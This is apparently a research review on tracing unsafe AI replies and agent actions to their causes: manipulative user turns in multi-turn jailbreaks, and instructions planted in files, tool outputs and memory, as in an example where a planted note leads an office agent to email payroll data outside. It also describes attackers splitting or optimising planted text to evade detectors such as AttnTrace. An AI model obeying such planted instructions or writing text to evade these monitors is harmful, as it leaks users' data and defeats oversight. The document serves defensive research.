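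A conversation often has more than one supported turn. The 824 conversations contain 1,522 labelled turns, or about 1.8 each. This fits the view that a small set of turns is responsible for the unsafe response at least as well as the view that a single turn is.

A gradual build-up could also produce these counts. In the earlier example with four equal turns, an investigator who tests each turn once would find at least one seemingly decisive turn in 85% of conversations, and an average of 1.8 in those conversations. The example's numbers are invented, so their resemblance to MTAG-Bench's is a coincidence. But an investigator who runs each edit only once cannot tell whether a few turns were indispensable or many each contributed a little.

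### MTAG-Probe

Replaying every turn is slow, so Subramanian and colleagues trained MTAG-Probe to predict the labels from the transcript. The model has about 400 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It encodes each turn separately, compares the encoded turns with one another, and then scores the conversation, each user turn and each piece of a word in those turns. It uses the assistant's replies as context but cannot attribute the failure to them.

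Finding the turns that made a conversation unsafe is evidently a different skill from recognising that the conversation is unsafe. When the stage that compares turns was removed, the model's accuracy on turns fell from 61.9 to 50.6, even though it became slightly better at detecting unsafe conversations.

Subramanian and colleagues compared the probe with directly asking two language models, the one that had given the unsafe reply and the safety judge. The test used 250 conversations, 100 of which had a labelled turn. F1 combines precision, the share of named turns that are correct, with recall, the share of correct turns that the method names.

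| | MTAG-Probe | Model's own account | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn F1 | 63.6 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Precision | 56.2% | 25.8% | 30.8% |
| Recall | 73.3% | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| Top-ranked turn is correct | 85.0% | 59.0% | 83.0% |
| Names a turn when none is labelled | 28.7% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

The safety judge ranked a correct turn first almost as often as the probe did. Its F1 score was lower than the probe's because it flagged too many turns and flagged at least one in nearly every conversation. An investigator who already knows that a conversation failed and only wants to know where to look first would gain little from using the probe instead of the judge.

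The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from thousands of examples labelled by the same procedure, and the other models did not. Those models were small open ones, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so the gap is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

When Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased every user turn, the probe's turn F1 on the full test set fell from 61.9 to 46.9, while its score for locating the right passage fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. They kept the original labels and did not replay the paraphrased conversations, so some of the drop may come from turns whose effect changed with the wording. Even so, a probe that detected what each turn contributed should have been more stable.

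False attributions are more common in difficult harmless conversations. Among 587 conversations that deal with sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons, the probe flagged at least one turn in 42.2%, a simple list of risky words in 37.1%, and the two language models in 81.6% and 93.9%. This would be a serious problem for a monitor that checks all conversations, but it matters less to someone investigating a known failure.

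### Deleting 15% of the user's words

Subramanian and colleagues deleted the 15% of the user's words that the probe ranked highest in each unsafe test conversation, kept the rest of the user's messages, and had the model regenerate every later reply. They ran the edited and unedited versions with three random seeds each and counted only the conversations in which the unedited replay still ended in an unsafe reply. In those conversations, the deletion made 84.3% of the final replies safe.

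Deleting the same number of words at random turned 49.5% of these failures into safe responses according to one judge and 43.1% according to another. Some would probably have become safe without any deletion, since replays vary randomly. The effect of choosing which words to delete is the difference between the probe and random deletion, which was 35 points with the first judge and 41 with the second.

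Checking only the final reply is also a lenient test. When Subramanian and colleagues required the replies after the deletion to be safe as well, the probe succeeded in 55.8% of cases with the first judge and 70.4% with the second. Random deletion succeeded in about 27% of cases with either judge.

These results are good evidence that the probe finds words that influence the model, but not that a single turn is decisive. In a conversation with nine user turns, the average turn contains about 11% of the user's words, so a 15% budget lets the probe delete a turn of average length and part of another, or spread its deletions over several turns. Under all three views, such deletions would often avert the unsafe response, because they may remove the one decisive turn, disrupt a small set of turns that only works when complete, or weaken many contributions at once.

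A fair test of the single-step view would compare deleting words only from the top-ranked turn with deleting the same number of words across several turns. If one turn was decisive, the first approach should avert the unsafe response about as often as the second.

Some of the control experiments come close to testing this, but they measure changes in the probe's verdict and leave the assistant's replies as they were. Deleting the probe's chosen words reversed its verdict in 48.4% of the unsafe conversations. Deleting random words within the same turns reversed it in 44.0%, compared with 11.2% for random words from anywhere. Most of the effect therefore came from choosing the right turns, not the right words within them. The probe's verdict also depended mainly on the earlier conversation. Deleting words only from the user's last message reversed it in 2.2% of cases, while deleting words only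 from earlier messages reversed it in 35.7%.

The words that the probe selects also influence other classifiers. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion on attack conversations from *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) and ran two existing safety filters on the results. Llama Guard's classification changed from unsafe to safe in 50.6% of cases, compared with 17.7% after random deletion. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7% and 15.2%.

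Deleting single words also leaves broken sentences, so a model may give a safe reply only because it can no longer tell what the user wants. *ICE* (2026), which examines how to test explanations of this kind, found that results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how text was removed. In 18 of its 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the words an explanation picked out did worse than random ones. Subramanian and colleagues found that overwriting words with spaces gave nearly the same result as deleting them (50.0% against 48.4% of the probe's verdicts), but both methods leave the same gaps in the sentence.

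### Two judges and two annotators

The number of failures available for the replay test depended heavily on the judge. The models that Subramanian and colleagues used as judges when building the dataset rated 99 of the 182 unedited replays unsafe. Gemma-4-31B, which was not used to build the dataset, rated only 51 unsafe. The probe's success rate was 84.3% in both groups, which is reassuring about the probe but does not show which replays were unsafe.

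Automatic judges often disagree this much. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 replies and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. On 6,442 examples that people had checked, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models judging attacked conversations did only slightly better than chance on average. This matters for the turn labels as well as the success rates, because each label in MTAG-Bench depends on a fall in one small judge's score. Using another judge might have changed which turns were labeled.

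The human annotators agreed much better, giving the same verdict on whether the outcome was unsafe in 90.7% of the 182 conversations (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78). They also marked the user turns they considered essential before seeing which words the probe had highlighted. In 108 of the 117 conversations that both judged unsafe, they marked at least one turn in common.

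Those 108 conversations contain 126 shared turns, an average of about 1.2 each. This is weak evidence for the single-step view because the count leaves out every turn that only one annotator marked. The annotators' agreement shows that people find the same turn important, but they were only reading transcripts, so it doesn't show that changing that turn would have averted the failure.

The words the probe highlighted included some from a turn that each annotator considered essential in 116 of the 117 conversations. Leave-one-out picked such a turn in 83 (70.9%), and choosing the same number of turns at random did so in 34.8%. Leave-one-out here only hid one turn at a time from the probe and recorded how far the probe's unsafe score fell, so these results don't show how well leave-one-out by replay would work. The method used here may also have missed turns that could replace each other. Some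 work on attacks uses a similar score as a training signal, and in that work *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also observes that the effect of the same message depends on when it comes.

### Synthetic conversations, small models and user turns

Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are mostly synthetic. Real users are more ambiguous, talk for longer and switch languages, and a real manipulator may be more patient than a model that has to produce an unsafe reply within about nine turns. The models under attack were Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, both far weaker than current models.

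Some evidence from conversations without an attacker suggests that a single earlier message can also sway current models. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) edited one earlier user message in each of 60 everyday conversations and left the final request, the images and the assistant's replies unchanged. In one example, the edit lowers a vehicle's height from 2.26 to 2.00 metres, so that it fits into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3. When a model had stepped in to prevent the danger, removing the danger from the earlier message led it to approve the plan in 70% to 83% of cases.

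The models were right to change their advice, so the change shows that they took context into account, not that they were vulnerable. Deng and colleagues also chose cases in which one earlier fact determines whether the plan is safe. The experiment therefore confirms that one message can be decisive for a strong model, but it does not measure how often this happens in manipulated conversations.

The restriction to user turns is a more basic limit, because a model's own replies can matter too. Li and colleagues applied Turn Surgery to 237 ordinary task conversations that had gone badly. Neutralising a single reply improved the result in 151 conversations (63.7%), and 100 of those had more than one reply for which this worked. Some of the improvement was due to chance. When they compared edited and unedited re-runs on one model, 57 of 219 edits helped and 35 did harm, with an average gain of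 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For an agent, the restriction also rules out tool outputs and memory entries. In the office conversation, MTAG-Probe could attribute the unsafe response to the role claims, the file request or the request for "the usual pack", but not to the planted note. If the user was honest, any of these results would wrongly implicate the user.

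## Whether unsafe actions can be traced to tool outputs and memory

Planted content should be easier to locate than conversational pressure. Files are supposed to supply information, so an instruction in a file about where to send payroll data is out of place. A manipulative request from a user is harder to spot because users are expected to give instructions, and it can look like an ordinary request. But finding a planted instruction does not show that it caused the unsafe action, since an agent can read the instruction, ignore it, and leak the data for some other reason.

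### Searching one long context

An investigator who knows that an output is wrong can treat everything the model read as one long text and look for the passages responsible. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) call this context traceback and test it in two settings. In one, they planted the same instruction, to give a wrong answer, at five random places in long documents, which they cut into 100-word passages. In the other, they added five false texts to a database of millions of entries, and the model read the 50 entries that best matched a question.

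TracLLM looks for the K passages that contributed most to the output, with K set to 5 in most tests:

1. Split the context into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group by its contribution to the probability of the output.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve the remaining groups and return to step 2, until each group is a single passage.

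An 11,000-word document takes about five rounds. Like delta debugging, the search discards large pieces early, but it ranks them by score instead of checking that the failure persists, so it does not guarantee a 1-minimal set. TracLLM runs the search three times, scoring groups differently each time: by the probability of the output given only that group, by the fall in probability without the group, and by the group's Shapley value. Each passage keeps its highest score from the three searches. For the Shapley value, TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions across orderings. A passage that supplies half of an argument contributes a lot when the other half is already present and almost nothing otherwise, so a full average could give it a low score.

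Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, avoid most of this computation by using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the output draws on each earlier word. Simply averaging the weights over a passage works less well, for two reasons. Attention collects on a few words or punctuation marks, and several passages that call for the same output share the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five most-attended tokens in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often. The score of passage t is

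α_t = (1/30) Σ (average attention to the top five tokens of t in sample b)

where the sum covers the samples that include t.

The table shows their comparison of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, where each method returns five passages. Precision and recall measure how well each method finds the passages that contain planted text.

| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Recall | Time | False texts: precision and recall | Time |
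|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 s | 27% | 27 s |
| Each passage on its own | 94% | 77% | 4 s | 77% | 2 s |
| Shapley values from a few orderings | 68% | 55% | 456 s | 75% | 146 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 s | 80% | 135 s |
| Plain average of attention | 77% | 63% | 2 s | 75% | 1 s |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 s | 95% | 8 s |

The planted instructions are sometimes split across two passages, so about six passages per document contain planted text. A method that selects only five can therefore reach a recall of at most about 82%, and AttnTrace is close to that limit.

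Leave-one-out does badly because removing one of five copies changes little when the other four remain. It gave both role claims in the office conversation a score of zero for the same reason. Scoring each passage on its own avoids this problem, and on the planted instructions it is as accurate as TracLLM and about a hundred times faster. But it fails when passages work only in combination. When Wang, Zou and colleagues planted two texts that together produced the wrong answer, scoring each passage on its own found 14% of the planted instructions, while TracLLM found 95%.

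These tests are easier than most investigations because the planted text usually contains the answer the model gives, so a method can succeed by matching words. Wang, Zou and colleagues ranked passages by their similarity to the output and reached 72% precision and 61% recall on the documents in the table, better than Shapley values from a few orderings. An office agent's email would share an address with the planted note but no wording with the role claims, so ranking by similarity would find only part of the cause.

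The strongest evidence that these methods find causes comes from removing the passages they identify. On one set of documents, each with three planted instructions, removing the five passages that TracLLM identified reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 3%. AttnTrace gave similar results for outputs from models whose weights are not public, using Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in. For GPT-5, removal reduced the rate from 60% to 0%. Neither comparison includes removing five random passages, but that would rarely have eliminated all three copies of the instruction from a document of about 110 passages.

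### Looking for instructions where data should be

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for text that reads like an injected instruction. It does not test whether that text influenced the output, so it does not need access to the agent's model.

The method first cuts the text wherever two neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model). It then uses a detector trained on short segments to find the earliest point at which the text so far looks contaminated, with a binary search to keep the number of checks low. It removes the segment at that point and repeats the search until the remaining text looks clean.

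The third step finds data that belongs to the injected instruction, such as the text an attacker wants the model to process. The detector often misses this material because it contains no instruction. PromptLocate therefore tests whether a candidate segment fits its surroundings:

inconsistency = log p(later text | earlier text) − log p(later text | earlier text + candidate)

A positive value means that the candidate segment makes the later text less likely, which suggests that the segment does not belong there. A small language model computes these probabilities. They describe the document's text rather than the agent's action, so a high score is evidence that someone inserted the segment, but not that the agent obeyed it.

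Jia and colleagues tested the method on seven language tasks and on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing office, banking and travel tasks. They report that it accurately localised eight existing attacks. It seems to work much worse on long documents. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran it on the long documents from their own tests, it marked an average of 1,173 tokens, of which 1,093 were clean. They suspect that its detector was trained on too few long texts. The method also cannot be expected to find false information that contains no instruction. If the note in the payroll case merely listed an outside address under "auditor", PromptLocate might miss it.

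AttnTrace can reduce false alarms on long texts by choosing which passages a detector reads. On its own, the general-purpose detector that PromptLocate adapts flagged every clean long document as contaminated. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack.

### Attackers who try to avoid being traced

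An attacker who knows about these methods will try to write text that changes the output without being found. Asking the model to cite the passages behind its answer is the easiest of these methods to defeat. When Wang, Zou and colleagues added to each false text a request that it not be cited, GPT-4o's precision fell from 88% to 50% on one set of questions.

TracLLM argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, an attacker cannot make a text effective without also making it traceable. The argument assumes that the output appears either only when every text in some set is present or whenever at least one of them is. If K is at least the size of the set, a search that uses exact Shapley values must then find every member.

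The office rule fits neither condition because it combines "and" with "or", so the guarantee can fail. In a longer conversation, the search might put c3, c4 and c5 in the same group. That group is enough to produce the email, so the group that contains c1 never adds anything. It scores zero, like an irrelevant group, and the search may discard it. Delta debugging returned only one of the two role claims for the same reason.

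Wang, Geng and colleagues attacked AttnTrace directly, using an optimisation algorithm to write text that would produce a chosen answer while attracting as little attention as possible. They limited AttnTrace to one layer of the model to make the attacker's task easier. The optimised text still produced the chosen answer in 94% to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace ranked it first every time the attack succeeded. They found it hard to push the text's attention measure below 0.3 without losing the effect, while clean texts typically stayed below 0.1. The experiment used one small model and one planted text at the end of the context, so it does not cover an attacker who spreads the influence across several texts.

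A second experiment comes closer to multi-turn manipulation. The researchers split each instruction into four pieces, scattered them through a document, and had GPT-4o-mini read it. They left out the user's own request because current models resist this attack fairly well when given one. With five guesses, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the planted passages. With ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of its guesses were wrong. Splitting an instruction makes it harder to trace, but AttnTrace can still find most of the pieces, at least when they are all in the context and together spell out the instruction.

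Jia and colleagues report that PromptLocate remained accurate against eight attacks designed to defeat its individual steps. Jinyuan Jia co-authored all three papers, so none of these robustness results comes from a fully independent group.

### Two scores for a whole trajectory

Unlike a set of documents, a trajectory has an order, and the agent's own replies and tool calls come between a possible cause and the action. Two simple scores extend the search to trajectories. Both rescore the recorded action y, whereas Causal Agent Replay lets the agent act again.

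The rise in likelihood measures how much more probable the action becomes when component c_i is revealed:

rise_i = log p(y | c_1, …, c_i) − log p(y | c_1, …, c_{i−1})

The fall in likelihood is leave-one-out applied to the log-probability of the action, averaged over its |y| tokens:

fall_i = (1/|y|) [log p(y | all components) − log p(y | all except c_i)]

In the office conversation, the email becomes possible only when the user asks for "the usual pack" (c5), so the rise assigns all the credit to that request. If the planted note had arrived last, it would have received all the credit instead. The rise is in effect a Shapley calculation that uses only the chronological ordering. The fall is equal for the note and the request, and zero for the role claims.

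Qian and colleagues use the rise to choose a component and then look for the responsible sentence within it. In one case, a user asks an assistant to read an email about a project, and the email contains an instruction to send private address data to an outsider. The rise was largest for the tool output containing the email, and the sentence scores pointed to the instruction. The result is encouraging, but the study has only eight trajectories, which a Llama model generated in scenarios the researchers designed.

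### The trajectory attribution benchmark

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* provides a much larger test. The agent took an unsafe action in 532 of its 1,351 trajectories, refused in 410, and carried out the user's task in 409. The trajectories come from AgentDojo and two parts of the security benchmark Agent3Sigma. The Stage part has multi-turn conversations, and the Canary part runs agents with real tools. Each trajectory has a label for the component that was the primary cause of the action. The table shows how often each score ranked that component first in 531 of the unsafe cases.

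| Unsafe actions | Cases | Rise | Fall (leave-one-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 231 | 35.1% | 60.2% |
| Agent3Sigma Stage | 186 | 31.2% | 59.7% |
| Agent3Sigma Canary | 114 | 36.8% | 32.5% |
| All | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Cause immediately before the action | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Cause further back | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |

The labelled cause came immediately before the action in 189 of the 531 cases (35.6%), so a rule that always picked the previous component would do slightly better than the rise. Leave-one-out does clearly better than that rule overall because it also identifies some earlier causes, but it was still wrong in almost two-thirds of the cases where the cause lay further back.

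Rescoring probably explains part of this drop. After an agent reads a planted instruction, it may write a plan that repeats the instruction or call a tool that begins to carry it out. Those later steps stay in the record when the instruction is removed, and they can keep the action probable. The same pattern appears in ordinary tasks. When the user's request was at least two components back, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 12.0% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the rise. The request was important, but by then the agent's own steps had made the task clear.

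Leave-one-out did almost equally well on AgentDojo, where attackers plant text in tool outputs, and on Stage, where the influence can develop across a conversation. These results give little support to the idea that planted content is easier to locate by its effect. The comparison is rough, because Stage trajectories are more than twice as long on average but their causes tend to be closer to the action.

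### More than one component

The benchmark also labels components that contributed without being the primary cause. The attack chain contains the components that prepare or pass on the manipulation, and the execution chain contains the steps through which the agent carries out the harm. In one example, the user builds a pretext over several messages and then makes a request that leads the agent to access credentials. The earlier messages form the attack chain, the later request is the primary cause, and the tool calls that follow form the execution chain.

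Leave-one-out is much better at recovering execution chains than attack steps. The three components it ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the labelled execution steps, depending on the source, but only 21% to 29% of the attack steps.

| Source | Unsafe trajectories with an attack chain | Attack steps found by leave-one-out | Attack steps found by the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 30 (13.0%) | 23.3% | 0% |
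| Agent3Sigma Stage | 85 (45.5%) | 21.4% | 46.9% |
| Agent3Sigma Canary | 12 (10.5%) | 29.2% | 62.5% |

The Stage row matters most for multi-turn manipulation because nearly half of its unsafe trajectories have an attack chain. In that row, the rise found more than twice as many attack steps as leave-one-out did. A message that builds a pretext can make the action more likely when it arrives but become unnecessary once later messages support the same story. An investigator who uses only leave-one-out will then see the final request and the tool calls but miss the preparation. The rise is therefore worth computing too, even though it is worse at finding the primary cause.

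About 24% of the unsafe trajectories have an attack chain, and the chains average only about 1.4 components. The benchmark cannot settle whether unsafe actions come from a single cause, a small set of causes or a gradual build-up, even though these figures seem to favour the first two, because its protocol requires exactly one primary cause in every trajectory. The protocol has this rule because naming a set of equal causes was expected to increase disagreement among annotators. Under the rule, annotators would have to choose one primary cause for the office conversation, although both the note and the final request are necessary.

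The labels are also judgements made by reading the trajectories. Language models proposed and checked the labels, and humans reviewed them, but the procedure does not include re-running the agent without the labelled component. The 54.1% score therefore measures how often leave-one-out agrees with these judgements, and some of the disagreements may be labelling mistakes. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

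### Asking about one aspect of an action

Part of the difficulty is that "what caused this action?" can be too vague. Liu and colleagues have the investigator ask a narrower question, such as which policy an action rests on or where a value in it came from. For each question, the method writes an alternative to the recorded action that leaves out the aspect in question. It then measures how sensitive a small model's preference for the real action over the alternative is to each token in the history. The weight of token i is

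w_i = a_i · exp(R_i / τ)

where a_i is this sensitivity, R_i is the token's similarity to the question, and τ controls how much the similarity counts. The method adds up the weights in each step of the history and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps do not win merely by being long. Three small models produce rankings in this way. If they agree on the first place, the method accepts that step, and otherwise another small model chooses among their top candidates.

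The question affects how highly the original source ranks. In 40 trajectories, Liu and colleagues kept the action the same but replaced the original question with a valid one about a different relation. The average reciprocal rank of the original source, which is 1 when that source always ranks first, fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

Their benchmark has 1,396 questions. They compared the full method with several large models that read the whole trajectory, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. The table shows how often each named the right source.

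| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Which policy governed this action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure affected this action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

This is the best evidence that planted content is easier to locate than other causes, but the four rows differ in more than the type of cause. The unsafe actions come from AgentDojo, while the other questions come from a benchmark of simulated customer service. The reader also knows from the question that the action was unsafe, and the record often contains an obvious attempt to hijack the agent.

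A comparison with the trajectory attribution benchmark suggests that much of the success comes from recognising the planted instruction. On unsafe AgentDojo runs, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 60.2% of cases, compared with 98.8% for a model that only read the record. The gap is only indicative because the two studies used different labels and selections. But a model reading the record can find a planted instruction from its content, without having to detect its effect on the action as leave-one-out must.

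Recognition can identify the wrong cause by picking out the most suspicious text. In one example from the trajectory attribution benchmark, the agent ignored an injected instruction and completed the user's task. An investigator who blamed the injected instruction for the agent's final action would be wrong. The same mistake is possible after an unsafe action, because the agent may have ignored the planted note and given in to the user. Removing the note and re-running the agent would show whether the note caused the action.

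Liu and colleagues' method has particular trouble with information that recurs. When it selected the wrong source for a value, it selected a later mention of the same information 73.3% of the time. In the payroll case, it might select the agent's own draft of the email instead of the note that supplied the address. Each question in the benchmark has one labelled source. Reviewers flagged 246 questions (17.6%) because another source was plausible, and they settled on one after discussion.

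### Causes that arrive through memory

Tracing an action to a memory entry is in principle no harder than tracing it to a tool output, even if the entry was stored days or weeks earlier, because the entry becomes part of the context once the agent retrieves it. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested TracLLM on a healthcare agent that read 50 memory entries, three of them planted. The five entries TracLLM identified included 98% to 100% of the planted ones. Removing the entries it identified reduced the attack success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%.

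Those entries were written to make the agent misbehave, but a misleading memory need not look suspicious. Qian and colleagues describe a financial assistant told to discourage expensive purchases. A user ignores its advice, buys a costly laptop and later reports that it helped them earn $800. When the user then asks about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommends it. The rise was highest for the user's report about the laptop, and within that report the sentence about the $800 scored highest. Nobody planted this memory, but someone who wanted to change the assistant's advice could have told the same story.

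Their sentence-scoring method ranked a correct sentence first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the advantage is small. A sentence counted as correct only if all five annotators had marked it, which favours sentences that are easy to notice.

When an action is traced to a memory entry from an earlier conversation, the investigator must also find out why the agent wrote that entry. In the laptop case, the user's report and the recommendation are in the same trajectory. If the agent had stored only a note such as "expensive tools pay for themselves", the investigator would have to find the conversation that produced the note and repeat the attribution there to explain why the agent wrote it. This requires a record of when and why the agent wrote each entry. Errors would also accumulate across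 the two stages. If each stage had the 54.1% accuracy of leave-one-out on unsafe actions, and the errors were independent, both stages would be right only 29% of the time.

The tool outputs and memory may also contain no suspicious entry. STAC chains tool calls that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Similarly, a memory such as "the original was deleted because a compressed copy exists" could be accurate and free of manipulation, yet still contribute to the loss of a document.

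### Asking the question before the action

The same counterfactual test can help stop an unsafe action if a guard applies it before the agent's tool call runs. Two defences from 2026 do this. According to Liu and colleagues, AttriGuard attributes each tool call either to the user's intent or to untrusted content. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* notes that CausalArmor measures the influence of components by removing them. Such a guard only has to determine whether the agent would still make the call without the content it fetched, so it doesn't need to rank every turn.

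Speed is a bigger constraint for a real-time check than for an investigation. Wang, Geng and colleagues say the time available ranges from less than a second to a few seconds. AttnTrace usually takes 10 to 20 seconds, although its 30 samples need only about a second each and could run in parallel. Liu and colleagues' method takes 2.8 seconds with one small model and 7.4 seconds with three run one after another.

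A guard also has to distinguish harmful dependence on fetched content from ordinary dependence. The office agent's email depends on the planted note, because without it the agent would have no outside address. But when an honest user asks the agent to write to the auditor named in a contract, the agent also needs an address from a file. A guard that blocked every call that depended on fetched content would stop that email too.

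## Whether different judges, re-runs and annotators name the same turn

Researchers who report the accuracy of attribution methods usually assume that each failure has one decisive turn. They can check this by giving several experts the same log, having several judges score the same replies, or repeating a replay. If each attempt yields a different turn, the result depends more on the procedure than on what happened in the conversation.

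### Experts who read the same log

Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read the same 289 logs of agent teams answering general questions for the benchmark MP-Bench (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*). Each expert independently marked every action they considered wrong and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

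The experts differed partly because they had different ideas of a correct run. An expert who thinks the agent should search the web before writing code will count an early attempt at code as a mistake. Another may accept either order and look for the mistake elsewhere.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about decisive steps, because the experts were asked to mark every incorrect action. A step with one vote may be a small slip that the other two experts overlooked. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators each named a single decisive step per run. Before any discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show their initial disagreement.

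Language models also agree with each other more often than by chance. Jin and colleagues asked three models to name the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. The models were unanimous in 51% of cases and split two to one in 23%, and people settled the other 26%. The runs averaged about 26 steps, so three random guesses would almost never coincide. Many failures seem to contain a step that stands out to a reader, though similar models may also agree because they share misconceptions.

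Some failures have several right answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14, for one or more of these reasons:

- In 9 cases, the agents made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
- In 5 cases, one agent gave a poor instruction and another carried it out badly.
- In 7 cases, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

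GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are tiny, and the review came from comparing the models' answers with the labels, which may have exaggerated the gap. But Ma and colleagues also re-ran failed tasks with changed plans or instructions, and found that different changes could each fix the same failure. Two annotators can therefore name different steps in such a failure and both be right.

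People may agree more about manipulated chats. The two annotators of MTAG-Bench usually marked at least one turn in common, although each could mark several, which makes overlap more likely.

### Ranked answers and single labels

To allow for several answers, In and colleagues rank the steps in each log by how many experts marked them and compare this ranking with a model's. Their measure is

DCG = Σ g_k / log₂(k + 1)

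where g_k is the value of the step that the model puts in position k, which is higher if more experts marked it. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score from 0 to 1, called nDCG. Suppose that the experts marked only one step and the model ranks it second. The model scores 1/log₂3, or 0.63, whereas a test that accepts only the top answer would give it nothing.

When its top five positions were counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining one answer from each of three different models gave best scores of 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that language models did badly on Who&When because the benchmark allowed only one answer. Their evidence for this is weak because they used newer models as well as a more forgiving score, and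 newer models also do much better on Who&When itself.

Single labels make methods easy to compare, because on any benchmark a predicted step either matches the label or does not, whereas the nDCG score depends on how many experts took part and how strict they were. A single label also gives an engineer a place to start. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a log may contain hundreds of steps and that tracing it by hand is prohibitively expensive, but it also acknowledges that the labels are costly and often ambiguous.

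A short ranked list keeps most of this convenience. On one set of runs from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the classifier built by Jin and colleagues ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases and in the top five in 78%. A rival method ranked it first in 19% and in the top five in 75%. An engineer willing to inspect five steps would gain little from the better classifier, so the single-label score greatly overstates the practical difference between the two.

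### How the judge's threshold moves the first unsafe turn

A judge has to decide when a failure happened before anyone can look for the turn that caused it. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) examined this decision in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. An automated attacker pursued five harmful objectives against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models then scored every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A reply counted as a failure if at least two judges gave it 4 or more.

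Four conversations failed, and in all four every judge gave the failing reply at least 4. The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which rarely matters. But the threshold can still change the result. In one conversation the judges gave the first reply 1, 2 and 1, and the second reply 4, 5 and 4:

| Lowest score that counts as unsafe | First unsafe turn |
|---|---|
| 2 | Turn 1 for one judge, turn 2 for the others |
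| 3 or 4 | Turn 2 for all three |
| 5 | Turn 2 for one judge, none for the others |

A threshold of 2 counts a polite refusal as unsafe, so no sensible judge would use it. For this conversation, the answer stays the same across the thresholds people might reasonably choose.

The location of the failure is less stable in *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. The judge labelled each reply SAFE, LEAKY or UNSAFE. In 224 conversations that began safely, the first UNSAFE reply came at turn 3, but in 93 of these (42%) the reply at turn 2 was already LEAKY. If LEAKY replies count as failures, the failure in those 93 conversations moves from turn 3 to turn 2, so the user's third message can't have caused it.

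A judge who checks only the last reply would miss failures followed by a safe reply. Of the 2,521 conversations with an UNSAFE reply at turn 2, 495 (20%) were SAFE again at turn 3.

An investigator can check whether the attribution depends on the threshold by finding the first unsafe turn at two or three plausible settings. A panel of judges reduces the effect of one judge's odd score but doesn't resolve differences of principle. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), the Haiku judge marked most replies in one category as unsafe because its standard was that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields at all. In the MTAG-Bench replays, the choice of judge also changed the number of failures to explain.

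ADVERSA is too small to show how often judges would disagree about the first unsafe turn. It has one conversation for each pairing of objective and model, and three of its four failures came in the first round, when there was no earlier turn. The judges also saw each reply without the earlier rounds, so they could not recognise a reply that was harmful only in context.

### Ten replays of each version

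Even with a fixed judge, random sampling can make a replay end differently. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same label every time.

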